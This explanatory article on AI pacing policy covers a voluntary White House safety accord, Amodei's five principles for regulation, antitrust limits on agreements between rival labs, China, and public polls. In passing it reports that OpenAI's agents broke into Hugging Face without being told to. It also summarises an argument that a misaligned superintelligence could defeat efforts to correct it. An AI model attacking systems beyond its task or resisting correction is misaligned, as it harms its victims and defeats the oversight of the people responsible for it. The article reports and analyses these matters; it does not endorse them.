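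The accord's weak point is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the text mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would then have a reason to be lenient.

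The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply with all four layers while training its next model as fast as its chips allow. Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord would not slow the race.

Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

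### The five principles of Part 2

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei argued that voluntary agreements were not enough. Even if most companies behave safely, he wrote, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He proposed five elements for a US law:

- **Risk assessment:** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
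- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** The law holds back more capable models until safety and security have improved to match.

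The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Anthropic also adopted some measures on its own. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training that model, though safety and security staff can use it during that time. It has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

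Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and would otherwise immediately use each one to help develop the next, a 14-day wait removes 12% of the time each model has for that work, and a 90-day wait removes 75%. Anthropic can probably wait 14 days without losing its place in the race, but few companies would choose to wait 90 days unless their rivals had to do the same.

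The six-week training delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than an essay, because it slows the company down even if Congress never passes a law. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November. But investors did not seem worried. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reputation for caution can have commercial value.

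The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Sam Altman had taken OpenAI employees through three proposals for pacing AI development that the industry was discussing. It said developers were unlikely to agree on one, because they would first have to agree on how to measure capability, and any measure would favour some of them over others. In September, for example, a limit based on mathematics scores would have restricted OpenAI first, because GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while one based on software engineering would have restricted Anthropic first.

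### Why the companies can't simply agree

Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in almost all cases, whatever the competitors' motives. A company can be fined up to $100 million, its managers can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to hold back more capable models until June, they would run a serious legal risk.

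A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 a professional society argued before the US Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition is good for the public.

European authorities have also punished companies for agreeing on how fast to improve a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back an improvement that protected the public. But a model can be both dangerous and useful, and a regulator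 would struggle to tell whether the companies had slowed down for safety or to save money.

Any company can lawfully slow down by itself, as Anthropic has. Competitors can usually agree on testing standards, as long as they don't use them to exclude rivals or fix release dates. They can also lobby together for a law. Musk's idea of letting competitors examine unreleased models is legally riskier, because it would show each company what the others were about to sell.

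The president's signature on the White House Accord would not excuse an illegal agreement. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval gives no immunity from antitrust law. Congress can grant immunity, however, and the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A law along the lines of Amodei's five principles would avoid the problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

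### Those who want to stop

Some people think pacing would only delay a disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's first essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the fullest argument for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers don't understand how the AI models they train work inside, so they can't choose a model's goals precisely. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could defeat any attempt to correct it, so its makers would get no second try. If they are right, it makes no difference which company builds one first, and careful procedures can't make building it safe.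 Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would build AI first, its benefits are too large to give up, and developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company's own judgement, as did OpenAI's Charter promise to help a safer rival.

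Supporters of a ban can reply that pacing needs China's cooperation too. A ban might be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to find out whether a large training run was under way, while pacing would require them to judge how capable the resulting model was. But governments would give up far more under a ban, so they would have stronger reasons to refuse or cheat. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can learn to control a superintelligence by studying weaker systems first.

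### Lost benefits and the case for innovation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. Amodei also takes seriously the lives that could be lost through delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The argument for slowing down depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of disaster. As a rough calculation, suppose AI will eventually save 10 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay means 10 million more deaths, and suppose the disaster people fear would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would achieve that should accept the delay,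 even with this large estimate of AI's benefits.

Andreessen rejects the premise, arguing in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is not alive, has no goals and will not decide to kill anyone. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the practical part of this claim, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to, whether or not they had goals in his sense. His firm invests in AI companies, which would lose money if the industry slowed down.

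In a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody living through the arrival of the printing press could have foreseen where it would lead. He therefore gives little weight to long chains of reasoning that end in extinction, and he favors going ahead with AI development, partly because China might otherwise take the lead.

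This ignorance applies to the benefits too, and it is usually a reason to keep options open. The staff who signed the July letter were asking for such an option. Cowen's supporters could answer that governments rarely give up powers to restrain a technology once they have them, and that the losses from restraint are easy to overlook because people don't notice when a medicine is never invented.

Zuckerberg and Huang rely on customers and courts instead, but these have much less power over a company whose AI could cause more damage than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it can't ensure safety on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees.

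### The argument from China

Sacks and others answered Amodei's first essay by arguing that if American companies slow down, America's adversaries will catch up. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that democracies can lead because they have a large advantage in compute.

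Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should move fast now so that it has time to be careful later. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If the country is two years ahead at the critical moment, he argues, it can use some of that time to make the technology safe, but a two-month lead would be too short.

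The plan works only if the leader slows down at the critical moment. Its managers would have to recognize that moment while investors and officials pressed them to continue and intelligence agencies warned that China was close. A lead also helps little if China can steal the model, and Aschenbrenner himself complained that the companies' security was poor.

Amodei thinks democracies can be careful without losing to China if they have "strong export controls" on chips and chipmaking equipment, limit China's remote use of data centres, and better protect models and research secrets. He also wants to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a rival's model. These measures would slow China and give American companies more time. But they could convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win rather than cooperate, which would make the third step of his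 plan harder.

It is unclear whether China is in the same race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that Americans might provoke such an effort by assuming it existed. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly pursue AGI and could catch up whatever their government intends. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese developers shared their American rivals' second thoughts. The two governments have begun to talk, and that month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

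### Critics of the whole debate

Late on 12 September, after Musk, Altman and Hassabis had backed Amodei, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to obtain rules that protect them from competition. Anthropic's delay meets part of his challenge. His suspicion is still reasonable, because a limit on how fast capabilities grow would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leading companies.

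The writer Cory Doctorow has long made a related argument about technology law. He opposed European rules that pushed websites to filter copyrighted material, partly because only the largest platforms could afford the filters. Licensed testers, embedded evaluators and secure data centres would also be expensive. Amodei's exemption for companies far from the frontier reduces this problem for small firms, but any firm that grew strong enough to threaten the leaders would still face it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who supports deliberate pacing, said that a "handful of entities" must not control the effort.

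Rules can protect incumbents and also prevent disasters. Aircraft certification makes it hard to start an aircraft company, but few passengers would want to abolish it. Lawmakers could reduce the unfairness to newcomers by paying for the required tests with public money or by setting stricter limits on the leading companies.

In *The Real AI Fight* (2023), Doctorow also dismissed the quarrel between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down, because both sides assume that programs for predicting words will grow into superhuman minds. He wanted more attention given to present harms, such as employers using unreliable software to replace or control their workers. Warnings that AI is enormously dangerous also make it sound powerful, which benefits the companies selling it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage without being superhuman minds, so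 the danger no longer depends on AI becoming superhuman.

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be harmful even if no race exists. People who believe they are in one may cut corners, reject cooperation and treat critics as disloyal. Talk of a race also helps companies that want subsidies or fewer rules, and officials who want larger budgets. But the competition must be at least partly real, since OpenAI's founders were setting salaries in response to DeepMind in private emails in 2015.

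### What surveys show about speed

Four surveys measured larger groups' views on the pace of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Gallup polled American adults in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned its own poll later that year. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

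| Survey | People and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, from a survey of 2,778, October 2023 | The speed of global progress over five years that would make them most optimistic, if it changed equally for all projects | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | Keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as quickly as possible | Rules 80%, speed 9% |
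| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | Not until proven safe, or never, 64%; fast and without regulation, 5% |
| AP-NORC | US adults, October 2026 | The pace of AI development | Most say it is too fast |

The researchers were far more divided than the public. They also answered three years ago, before agents could do a day's work or break into a company's computer systems, so their views may have changed. They had to assume that every project would change speed equally, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. Slightly more of them still wanted faster progress than slower, so competition is not the only reason people who build AI want to hurry.

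The wording of the public polls matters too. Gallup offered a choice between safety rules and speed, and few people will say they oppose safety. Neither Gallup's question nor the simpler one about pace mentioned that a slowdown might mean fewer medical advances, lower wages or a smaller American lead over China. The results are good evidence that Americans are uneasy, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law after hearing the arguments against it.

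Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Newsweek that some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.
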